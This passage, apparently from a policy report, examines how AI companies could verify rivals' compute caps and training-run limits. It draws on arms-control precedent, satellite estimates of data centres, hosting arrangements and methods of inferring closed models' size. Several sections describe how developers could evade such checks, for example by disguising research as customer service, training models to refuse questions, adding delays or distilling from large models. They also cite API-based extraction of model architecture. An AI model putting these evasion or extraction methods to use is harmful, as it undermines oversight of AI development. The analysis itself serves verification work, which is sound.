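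The trade-off does not explain every delay. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, the Soviets accepted an American proposal for a seismic station on their territory. The United States then withdrew the offer, citing export controls it had imposed after the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the main obstacle to a complete ban was that several American administrations did not want one. Coe and Vaynman reply to such arguments that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy only because the trade-off rules out sufficiently intrusive monitoring. That reply fits poorly with the 1979 case, since the Soviets had agreed to the monitoring. Coe and Vaynman also model monitoring as never producing a false alarm, which the Threshold Test Ban shows is unrealistic.

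The INF Treaty suggests that careful design can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. Monitors at the factory gates needed to know only whether a missile was a banned type, and the Americans devised a sensor that could show this without revealing details of the permitted missiles made there.

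How severe the trade-off is for an AI company depends on which secrets an inspector would see while examining the evidence. A rival can check a release date without learning anything confidential. To find out what a training run is for, an inspector might have to read the code, which could also reveal the methods that give the company its lead. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether the other side is complying. This works if both sides trust it to be competent, impartial and discreet.

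### What companies can do at each level

| Level | What states have used | What an AI company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote observation | Satellites, radar, seismic stations, spies | Buy satellite images, read financial filings and building permits, use a rival's products |
| Cooperative measures | Declarations, notifications, displays | Publish compute figures, give notice of training runs, let rivals test a model |
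| On-site inspection | Inspectors at declared sites, monitors at factory gates | Nothing, unless the rival agrees or a law requires it |

The biggest gap between states and companies is in remote observation. A company has no intelligence service, and it would break the law if it hacked a rival or bribed the rival's staff for secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify six main ways for states to check large-scale AI work, including national intelligence. They treat satellite images and public information only as supplements, but a company acting alone has little else.

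Even a state would learn only a limited amount about a rival's AI work from outside. In the 2025 report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Oxford researchers Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states can see the broad shape of one another's investments in compute and power. They doubt that even spying and hacking would give reliable, continuing access to the details of what a rival's data centres compute. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about this computation, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

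Companies could adopt cooperative measures sooner, because these require no new technology and no access to buildings. Just as arms control bans jamming satellites, each company could promise not to block accounts that rivals use to test its products. Declarations of compute would leave a dishonest company fewer plausible lies, provided that rivals had some independent evidence to check the declarations against.

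In a 2023 study, Baker is cautiously optimistic about agreements between states. The strongest verification system for each of the three main kinds of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures, although weaker earlier systems have. But few states have seriously tried to cheat under the strongest systems, and a perfectly hidden breach would not appear in the record. Baker, who did most of this work as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, recommends starting with a limited system that states can easily strengthen. For instance, inspectors checked medium-range missiles before the superpowers let them check long-range ones. By the same logic, an auditor with narrow duties could be a useful start if the companies agreed in advance on how to widen them.

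### Where AI differs from weapons

A state that destroys a missile in front of inspectors has one fewer missile, but a company that deletes a model's weights in front of them may still have another copy, and copying leaves the original unchanged. Agreements on AI therefore tend to focus on chips, which are physical and scarce, even though people fear the models. Baker notes that algorithms and data, the other sources of progress, are harder to track.

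Chips also have many legitimate uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a general dilemma in arms control, where states want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. The dilemma is sharper for AI developers because a data centre can switch between serving customers and training a model much faster than an aircraft factory can change what it makes. An inspector who counts the chips correctly may still not know which promise, if any, the company is breaking.

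Two other differences could make checking easier. AI companies often share suppliers, and some rent computers from competitors. Anthropic, for example, uses chips supplied by Google. A supplier may know about a large expansion long before it appears in satellite images. Intelligence agencies have discovered nuclear programmes in a similar way, by watching trade in specialised equipment. But contracts usually require suppliers to keep their customers' plans confidential, and suppliers also want to sell those customers more chips. Employees also move between AI companies far more freely than weapons scientists moved between the superpowers, though confidentiality agreements limit what they can tell a new employer.

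The IAEA can report a state to the United Nations Security Council, but other states then have to decide what to do. American companies, by contrast, are subject to a national government that can order them to hand over records, punish them for false statements and protect employees who report a breach. A declaration required by law is therefore more credible than a voluntary one. But the government might not share what it learns with a company's competitors, and its authority stops at the border, so American companies would depend on what their government could observe or negotiate to check a Chinese developer.

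## Compute caps: what can be seen of a rival's data centres

A cap on compute could limit the chips a developer owns, the chips it uses, or the share of them it devotes to research. The chips sit in data centres, the largest of which are hard to hide because they can draw as much electricity as a city and need permits, power lines and rows of cooling equipment. A rival can therefore estimate fairly well how many chips a known building holds. It is harder for the rival to learn who uses those chips, and harder still to learn what they are used for.

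### From cooling fans to chips

Companies can buy such estimates. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis sells a model of data-centre activity that relies on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A rival could also make its own estimates by following Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of AI data centres from mostly public evidence.

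Epoch first has to find the site, usually through news, company announcements or permits. In a satellite image, an AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling units on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Free low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs. Sharper commercial images, at 30 centimetres per pixel or better, show how many fans each cooling unit has.

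The fans matter because nearly all the electricity that enters the building turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to remove. Using the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch worked out how much heat a unit can remove given its type, its floor area and the number and size of its fans. It then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

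number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and other equipment)

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment, and the cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. If the type of chip is undisclosed, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. Multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each gives the site's capacity in FLOP per second. Since chips differ, Epoch converts this into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same combined peak speed. One H100 can perform at most 1.979×10^15 low-precision operations a second.

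Permits can be used to check estimates made from the images. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. Air-quality permits list a site's backup diesel generators, whose total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest new sites. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources give figures between 139 and 190 megawatts for the power of each building.

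The method can also fail badly. Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outdoor fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 95% of estimates would fall within a factor of about 1.7. American officials used the same 95% standard for Soviet nuclear tests. Suppose an agreement capped a site's IT power at 100 units. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 2.5% for a site exactly at the cap, a rival would have to ignore estimates below about 167. It would then catch a site at 150 about a third of the time and a site at 200 about three-quarters of the time.

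These odds may be optimistic. Epoch tuned its cooling model partly on the same reference cases it used to measure the model's errors, and the owners of those sites had no cap to evade. A developer that wanted to mislead a rival could choose a cooling design that is hard to assess from above.

### Colossus 2 and Horinger

Colossus 2 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* follows its construction almost month by month. Land clearing began in February 2025. By September there were 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, and in October the first group of chips was running. By June 2026 the site had an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents.

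That estimate is unusually well supported because SpaceX had disclosed chip numbers and power in its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. Estimates from the cooling equipment and the power supply were about 850 and 900 megawatts, close to what the filing implied. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranks Colossus 2 second in the world in November, behind a site of about 1,037 megawatts that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

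Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how the method works where companies disclose less. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used small visual clues as evidence that buildings were in use, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured ghosts around fans that were turning when the satellite passed. They excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. They inferred the chip types in each building from what Huawei was selling four months before it opened.

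| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 1,175 | about 476 |
| Projected IT power | 1,531 MW in early 2027 | 351 MW in early 2028 |

Horinger has about 18% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Huawei's chips do much less computation per watt. A rival that measured the power correctly but assumed the wrong chips could misjudge the computing capacity by a factor of two or more. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents for Horinger, so its true capacity could be less than half their central estimate.

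Cooling capacity also tends to exceed the capacity in use. The cooling at Horinger's four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* counts only 170, because one building was not yet running and the racks in the district are reportedly about 76% full.

### From power to a training run

A rival can convert power into the largest training run a site could have carried out. Suppose it knows that Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts but not which chips are inside, and assumes that they are all H100s. Each would need about 1.4 kilowatts, close to the 1,453 watts in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Suppose also that each performs 3.5×10^14 useful FLOP a second during training. This is an assumption, equal to about 18% of the chip's peak speed at low precision, and it allows for time lost while chips wait for data. Then:

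946 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 676,000 chips

676,000 × 3.5×10^14 ≈ 2.37×10^20 FLOP per second

10^27 ÷ (2.37×10^20) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or about 49 days

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used between 10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4o, its main model of 2024, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would be 20 to 100 times larger. The table shows how the time changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Whole site | One tenth of the site |
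|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 49 days | 490 days |
| The newer Nvidia chips that Epoch AI thinks are there | 30 days | 300 days |
| Newer chips, with twice as much useful work from each | 15 days | 150 days |

If the power estimate is off by a factor of 1.4, the 30 days could be anywhere from 21 to 42. The site would need about five days if its chips ran at their theoretical peak speed. No real training run could reach that speed, so a rival that wants a safe upper limit on the site's compute can start from it.

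On the second row's assumptions, Colossus 2 could perform about 1.2×10^28 FLOP in a year, so a rival could be fairly confident that nobody had done a larger run there. But the building would look the same whether its users had trained twelve models with 10^27 FLOP each, trained one and served customers the rest of the time, or trained none. Evidence of a particular run has to come from other sources, such as the finished model or on-site meters and chip records.

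The purpose of the largest data centres has not become easier to guess. SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, a site of nearly one gigawatt. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) predicted that a site of one gigawatt would make economic sense only for training a frontier model, because it would be larger than anyone needed for serving customers.

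### What developers do with their chips

The best evidence on how developers divide their chips between training, experiments and customers is their spending. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for customers). It estimates that about $500 million of the research spending went to the final training runs of models OpenAI released, and the rest went to experiments, generating training data and other work.

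Final training runs thus took about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending. A rival that knew OpenAI's exact capacity and assumed it all went into those runs would have overestimated their compute by a factor of about 14. These figures are rough because they come from investor documents that journalists saw in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter, and because Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread some research costs over several years.

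More recent figures do not separate out final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending that year at about $4.1 billion on research and training and $2.7 billion on inference. Both companies devoted about half or more of their compute to work other than serving customers. But OpenAI's share had changed within a year, so a rival could not safely apply last year's figure to this year's chips.

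### Rented and scattered capacity

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, and the details of who uses which building are often secret. To estimate what each developer uses, Epoch AI combines disclosures, financial reports and its own work on data centres. These are its estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
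|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

SpaceXAI, which has its own data centres, has the narrowest range. The ranges for Google and Meta are the widest because an outsider can estimate how many chips each company has, but not how it divides them among its AI laboratory, advertising and cloud customers.

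OpenAI's figure is based on its disclosure that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Where a developer hasn't disclosed its power use, spending is the next best evidence. Dividing a year's spending on compute by the cost of using one chip for a year gives the number of chips. At the end of 2024, Anthropic was spending about $3.6 billion a year, and Epoch AI assumes it paid about $1.95 an hour for each H100-equivalent. That gives 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 145,000 to 298,000. When Epoch applied both methods to OpenAI, the results agreed closely for the end of 2025, but for the end of 2024 the estimate from spending was about a third higher than the one from power.

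Epoch's estimate for Anthropic in 2025 relies on a rival's assessment. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute that year. Both figures could be right if Anthropic's chips were cheaper or most of them arrived late in the year. OpenAI also had an interest in how its investors saw a competitor, and Epoch widened its range to allow for this.

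A rival can learn less from forward commitments than from past spending. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* totals agreements with SpaceX, Google and others, but a rival would also need the price, the type of chip and the delivery schedule to work out how many chips will be running on a given date.

Some computing capacity is not on anyone's list. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on sites of at least about 100 megawatts. Ten unlisted sites of 90 megawatts each, with chips like those at Colossus 2, would together hold about a million H100-equivalents, almost as many as Colossus 2.

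A developer could also train one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres function as one, and they expect anyone breaking a ban to spread the work out to hide it. They wrote about agreements between states, and they recommend tracking chips from the few companies that make them instead of searching for secret data centres.

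Chip sales figures provide a crude check on a compute cap. Cottier and Bye put sales of Huawei's Ascend 910C chip at 907,000 by March 2026 and estimate that Horinger had taken about 11% of the stock by August. Other sites could hold at most the remaining chips, but sales figures don't show where those chips are or who rents them.

Renting also removes the early warning that construction gives. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI site, and expected access within the month. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates the site's power at 340 megawatts. Satellite images from June show no major changes to the building since February, so a rival relying on such images would not have detected the deal if the companies had kept it secret.

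### Rivals that host one another

Anthropic rents capacity at Colossus 1 from one competitor and chips from another, Google. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Google's TPU Moment* that Anthropic's S-1 showed roughly $400 billion of compute commitments tied to Google's chips. OpenAI also plans to buy Google's chips, according to The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips*.

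A host knows how many chips it has made available and when. It can also measure the electricity use and network traffic in its own building, which may hint at what the chips are being used for. Pretraining keeps many chips busy together for weeks with heavy traffic between them, while inference rises and falls with customers' demand. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart from inference, because the model produces vast numbers of answers during training, much as it does for customers. Scher and Thiergart think classifying work by power use alone would be difficult if the other side were trying to disguise it, though temporary access to the code would help.

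A company that only sells chips to a rival sees less than one that hosts the rival's computing. If OpenAI installs Google's chips in buildings that Google does not run, Google will know how many it delivered but will have no meters there. A host sees only the computing it provides. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave, so none of them could calculate Anthropic's total without the others' figures.

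Under the usual confidentiality terms, Google's cloud staff would breach the contract if they gave Google's model developers data on Anthropic's usage, and Google might also face a trade secrets claim. Sharing the data with other developers could raise antitrust problems. But a customer can waive confidentiality, so an agreement could require each developer to let its hosts confirm how much capacity it rents. Belfield argues that commercially sensitive information should raise no competition concerns if companies give it to governments or publish it, and that a third party can reduce the concerns when competitors need to share it.

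Some hosts also have large financial interests in the customers they would have to report. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over ten years.

Hosting also gives the two sides unequal views. Google can observe part of Anthropic's work, but Anthropic hosts none of Google's training. A tenant can still learn something about its host. As long as Anthropic occupies all of Colossus 1, it knows that SpaceXAI is not training anything there.

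### Caps on capacity owned, capacity used and research

Rivals can publicly check a cap on owned capacity if it applies to large sites and leaves a wide margin. They can also see a breach coming, because data centres take months to build. The time from the start of land clearing to the first working chips was eight months at Colossus 2 and about 20 months at Horinger. Rivals would have to keep checking, because the power of the world's largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. They would probably notice a developer that built twice its cap, but not one that exceeded it by 20%. However, a cap on owned capacity would barely restrain OpenAI or Anthropic, and for Google and Meta it would count many chips that have nothing to do with frontier models.

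A cap on the capacity a developer uses would serve the agreement's purpose better, but outsiders can detect only large breaches of it, and late. Epoch published its estimates for December 2025 in September 2026. OpenAI's computing capacity had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate it would nearly triple in those nine months. A rival could therefore learn that a developer was within its cap in December when, by September, the developer was far above it. Verifying this cap would require regular reports from the hosts, which a third party could add together without showing any developer the others' figures. A few large suppliers provide most of the capacity, so this would need much less access than inspecting the developers, though smaller or foreign hosts could still be missed.

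Outsiders cannot verify a cap on compute for research without access to the company. AI Futures Project proposes such a cap, which would require developers to use, for example, at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. The best public evidence would be a company's accounts. Anthropic had about $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025 and a reported gross margin of 40%, which implies that it spent $2.7 billion on inference and that about 60% of its compute spending went to research. If the margin had been 30%, the research share would have been 54%, and if it had been 50%, the share would have been 67%. A rival could therefore have seen that Anthropic was far above a 30% limit on research, but could not have distinguished a research share of 28% from one of 35%.

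A developer could also disguise research as service to customers, for example by having an outside company use its models to generate training data and then sell the data back. AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on data generated by customers' use of their models, and would give auditors extensive internal access to check compliance. It would also set a minimum share for safety research, perhaps 25%, and require developers to publish most of the code and results. Rivals could read that work, but they would need the auditors to tell them how much compute it took.

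## Training-run limits: estimating size and ability from a released model

A developer whose chips are capped can still put most of them into one enormous training run. An agreement might therefore limit the run itself, for example by banning any that uses more than 5×10^25 FLOP. Satellite images cannot show how a developer divides its chips among runs, so the main evidence is the finished model. Once the developer releases it, rivals can buy access and try to estimate its training compute and measure its abilities. They can usually measure the abilities much more accurately than they can estimate the compute.

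### Two formulas for training compute

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a model multiplies each of its weights, also called parameters, by a number and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. During training, the software also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. If a model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, its training compute C is therefore:

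C ≈ 6ND

Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains how the group calculates training compute, counts only these active parameters in N.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, typically 30–50% in large training runs. OpenAI disclosed that an image model it trained in 2020 took roughly 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 1.25×10^14 operations a second. The training run therefore used about 8.1×10^21 FLOP at 30% utilisation, or 1.35×10^22 at 50%.

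Epoch AI uses the first formula where it can, because that formula does not require guessing the utilisation. But both formulas need facts that developers of closed models, whose weights are private, often keep secret. When a developer reports the main details, Epoch treats its estimate as accurate to within a factor of 3, with 90% confidence. The margin widens to a factor of 10 when some details are ambiguous, and to a factor of 31 when Epoch must rely on plausible ranges for things like the training time.

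Suppose a rival estimates that a model has 200 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Then C is 6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13), or 2.4×10^25 FLOP, about half the cap of 5×10^25. If the parameter estimate could be off by a factor of two and the token estimate by a factor of three, the true figure could be anywhere from 4×10^24 to 1.4×10^26. The developer might have used less than a tenth of the cap or almost three times the cap.

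The two guesses are unlikely to both be as wrong as possible in the same direction. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3.7, and the range narrows to between 6.5×10^24 and 8.8×10^25, which still includes the cap. To keep false alarms to 2.5%, as in the earlier examples, the rival has to ignore any estimate below about 1.8×10^26. It would then catch 18% of runs at twice the cap and 93% of runs at ten times the cap.

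Rivals can therefore detect very large breaches. In July 2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or ten times the cap in this example. Epoch also estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, an error of a factor of 3.7 equals almost ten months of growth.

### Clues to the size of a closed model

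Outsiders have several clues to a closed model's size or training compute, but each can be misleading even if the developer isn't trying to conceal anything.

| Clue | What it suggests | How it could mislead by accident | How a developer could mislead on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Larger models cost more to run | Different profit margins, more efficient serving | Charge far more or less than the model costs to run |
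| Output speed | Models with more active parameters respond more slowly | Newer chips, different designs | Add delays, or give the model extra chips |
| Recalled facts | Models with more parameters in total store more facts | Refusals, unusual training data | Train the model to refuse obscure questions |
| Benchmark scores | More training compute usually raises scores | Better training methods, test questions in the training data | Release a weaker version |
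| Disclosures | Whatever the developer reports | Vague terms, rounded figures | Leave out part of the training, or lie |

Different clues give very different estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. According to the online notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI charged $75 for a million tokens of input and $150 for a million tokens of output, which was 15 and 10 times the price of GPT-4o. If price were proportional to size and OpenAI had trained both models on the same amount of text, GPT-4.5 would have taken at least ten times as much compute. Epoch AI's estimates are less than a factor of two apart, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and 6.4×10^25 for GPT-4.5, though it marks both as low-precision. The notes also quote OpenAI's chief system architect describing the project as "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times the compute of GPT-4, GPT-4.5 took about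 2×10^26 FLOP, three times Epoch's estimate.

Prices can also fall while a model stays the same size. OpenAI says it lowers costs and shortens response times by continually measuring and improving the system that runs its GPT-5.6 models. Speed is also hard to interpret. When Epoch AI timed models on longer and longer prompts, the response times of GPT-5.6 models rose faster than prompt length, while those of Claude Sonnet 5 rose roughly in proportion to it. Epoch concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic had made very different design choices. A rival that learned to judge size from the speed of one company's models could therefore badly misjudge the size of the other's.

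Researchers have obtained more precise results from the interfaces through which programmers use closed models. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues showed separately in 2024 that an outsider could work out a model's inner dimension. This is the length of the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. Their methods relied on the probabilities that interfaces reported along with the text, and on a setting that let users make particular words more or less likely. Most providers have since restricted these features.

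Ellis and colleagues then tested how much an outsider could still learn from the restricted interfaces and from response times. On 32 open models, whose sizes they could look up, their estimates of the inner dimension were off by 23% on average. For models with more than three billion parameters, their estimates of the total parameter count were off by about 53% on average. These estimates are accurate enough to be useful. However, for models with billions of parameters, the method needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost between $1 million and $3 million per model at the prices OpenAI once charged for GPT-4o. A rival could afford this, but the developer might notice the traffic. The tests also provide little evidence about how well the method would work if a developer deliberately disguised its response times.

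### Size estimates from recalled facts

A model cannot work out an obscure fact, such as the year a little-known museum opened, so it must have stored it, and its storage capacity is limited. Morris and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Someone can therefore estimate how many parameters a model has by measuring how many obscure facts it can recall.

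*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from its score on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Many were about when an institution was founded or what a little-known computer scientist worked on. Li first tested 93 open models of known size and found that each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. This relationship can be used to estimate the size of any closed model from its score. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The true uncertainty is probably greater, since only two of the sizes Li used for calibration were around a trillion parameters or more.

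Some of the method's estimates were far off even for models of known size. It put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, at about 490 billion, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion. Turning on DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning mode, which makes it work through a question before answering, raised its score by 17 points. Under Li's formula, that would multiply its estimated size by 12, although its weights were the same.

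Refusals also distort the results, because the test counts a refusal as not knowing the answer. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 at 236 billion, but Li does not think the model shrank. The later versions decline to answer far more often. At one of the harder levels, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of questions and its successor refused 85%. Anthropic presumably wanted its models to stop making up answers, but a developer that wanted a model to look small could deliberately make it refuse more often.

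The method also assumes that models of the same size recall about the same number of facts regardless of when they were built. This has held so far, as Li found no clear improvement in recall at a given size among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. But *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) found that frontier models had stored nearly all the facts in its tests and often failed to retrieve them. If developers improve retrieval, the method will overestimate their models' size.

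For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that factual recall tracks the total number of parameters much better than the number active for each token. The N in the formula 6ND is the active number, so even an exact estimate of the total would not supply it. If GPT-5.5 had 4.7 trillion parameters, N would be 470 billion if the model used one in ten for each token, and 157 billion if it used one in thirty.

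The number of training tokens is even harder to estimate, because two models of the same size can look much alike from outside even if one was trained on three times as much text. In the earlier example, a rival that knew N exactly but could be wrong about D by a factor of three in either direction would estimate training compute at between 8×10^24 and 7.2×10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the cap.

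### Estimates from benchmark scores and disclosures

A rival can estimate training compute without knowing N or D by using a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Epoch AI took models with known training compute and fitted a curve for each benchmark relating compute to score. For a closed model, it found the compute that matched the model's score on each benchmark and used the median. Epoch tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. For example, DeepSeek-V2 took 1.0×10^24 FLOP to train, and the method gave 4.6×10^24.

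Epoch searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. By mid-2025 it had found 33. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not rule out that they were above it. A rival checking compliance with a cap at that level would have been unsure about all 22, even though none of their developers had signed a cap that gave them a reason to hide anything.

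Disclosures can narrow the range, but less than one might expect. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch derived a range of 1.1×10^25 to 10^26 FLOP from this, so a truthful statement from the developer still left a ninefold uncertainty, due in part to chip prices, utilisation and the meaning of "a few". Declaring the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D) would be far more useful, and rivals could compare the declared size with the model's price, speed and recall of facts. This comparison would expose only gross lies, because rivals would have to allow for honest discrepancies as large as the sevenfold error for Nemotron-70B.

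A rival can sometimes tell whether a release required a new training run. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to obscure questions. Models that share weights often make up the same wrong answer, while separately trained models rarely do. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update. Successive versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 agreed on fewer than 10% of such questions, which suggests new runs or heavy retraining. These comparisons involve few questions, some fewer than ten, so they justify asking the developer about a run but don't prove that one took place.

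### Why ability is a weakening guide to compute

A rival that infers compute from ability has to assume that reaching a given level of ability takes about as much compute as it did before. Better training methods keep reducing the amount needed. Li found that, among open models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, rose by about two percentage points a month. A curve fitted to last year's models would therefore overestimate the size of this year's. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores because the model came out later than the others Epoch had assessed this way.

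Reinforcement learning abruptly changed the relation between pretraining compute and performance. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use much more reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. Epoch estimates that this let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training could now get the same result with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training. Epoch stresses that the tenfold figure is rough and depends on the benchmark.

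OpenAI used the new methods on a smaller model, and in August 2025 it released GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks such as coding. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining if OpenAI had continued the pattern of earlier generations. A rival that assumed better models take more compute would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 took more than GPT-4.5.

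Epoch estimated that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. A limit on final training runs would not have covered any of this growth. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, because reinforcement learning was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Ability might then track compute more closely again for a while, but a rival would first have to recalibrate its estimates.

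Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI asks whether the larger model's compute should count toward the smaller one's total. An agreement would need a rule on this, because a company could otherwise train a very large model before the cap took effect, keep it private, and use its outputs to build strong models that stay within the cap. It would also need one for a developer that stops a run just below the limit and later continues from the same weights. Epoch's database includes the compute of any earlier model that a developer builds on, which would be a sensible rule for this case.

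Finally, a model can do better on a test by computing for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was one of the first models built to do this. Epoch AI does not estimate the training compute of such reasoning models from benchmark scores, because part of the score comes from compute used after training. It could conclude only that o1 and o3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, based on the models they were likely built on and OpenAI's computing resources. Most frontier models now reason this way, so the benchmark method no longer works for the models most relevant to a cap.

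### Measuring ability directly

Despite these problems, a rival can still measure how capable a released model is. It can buy access, run the same tests on that model and its own, and repeat them whenever it likes. It can also vary how long the model reasons to find out whether a high score depends on a lot of computation.

No single benchmark is enough, because strong models get nearly everything right on easy ones and weak models get nearly everything wrong on hard ones. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method that educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

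expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

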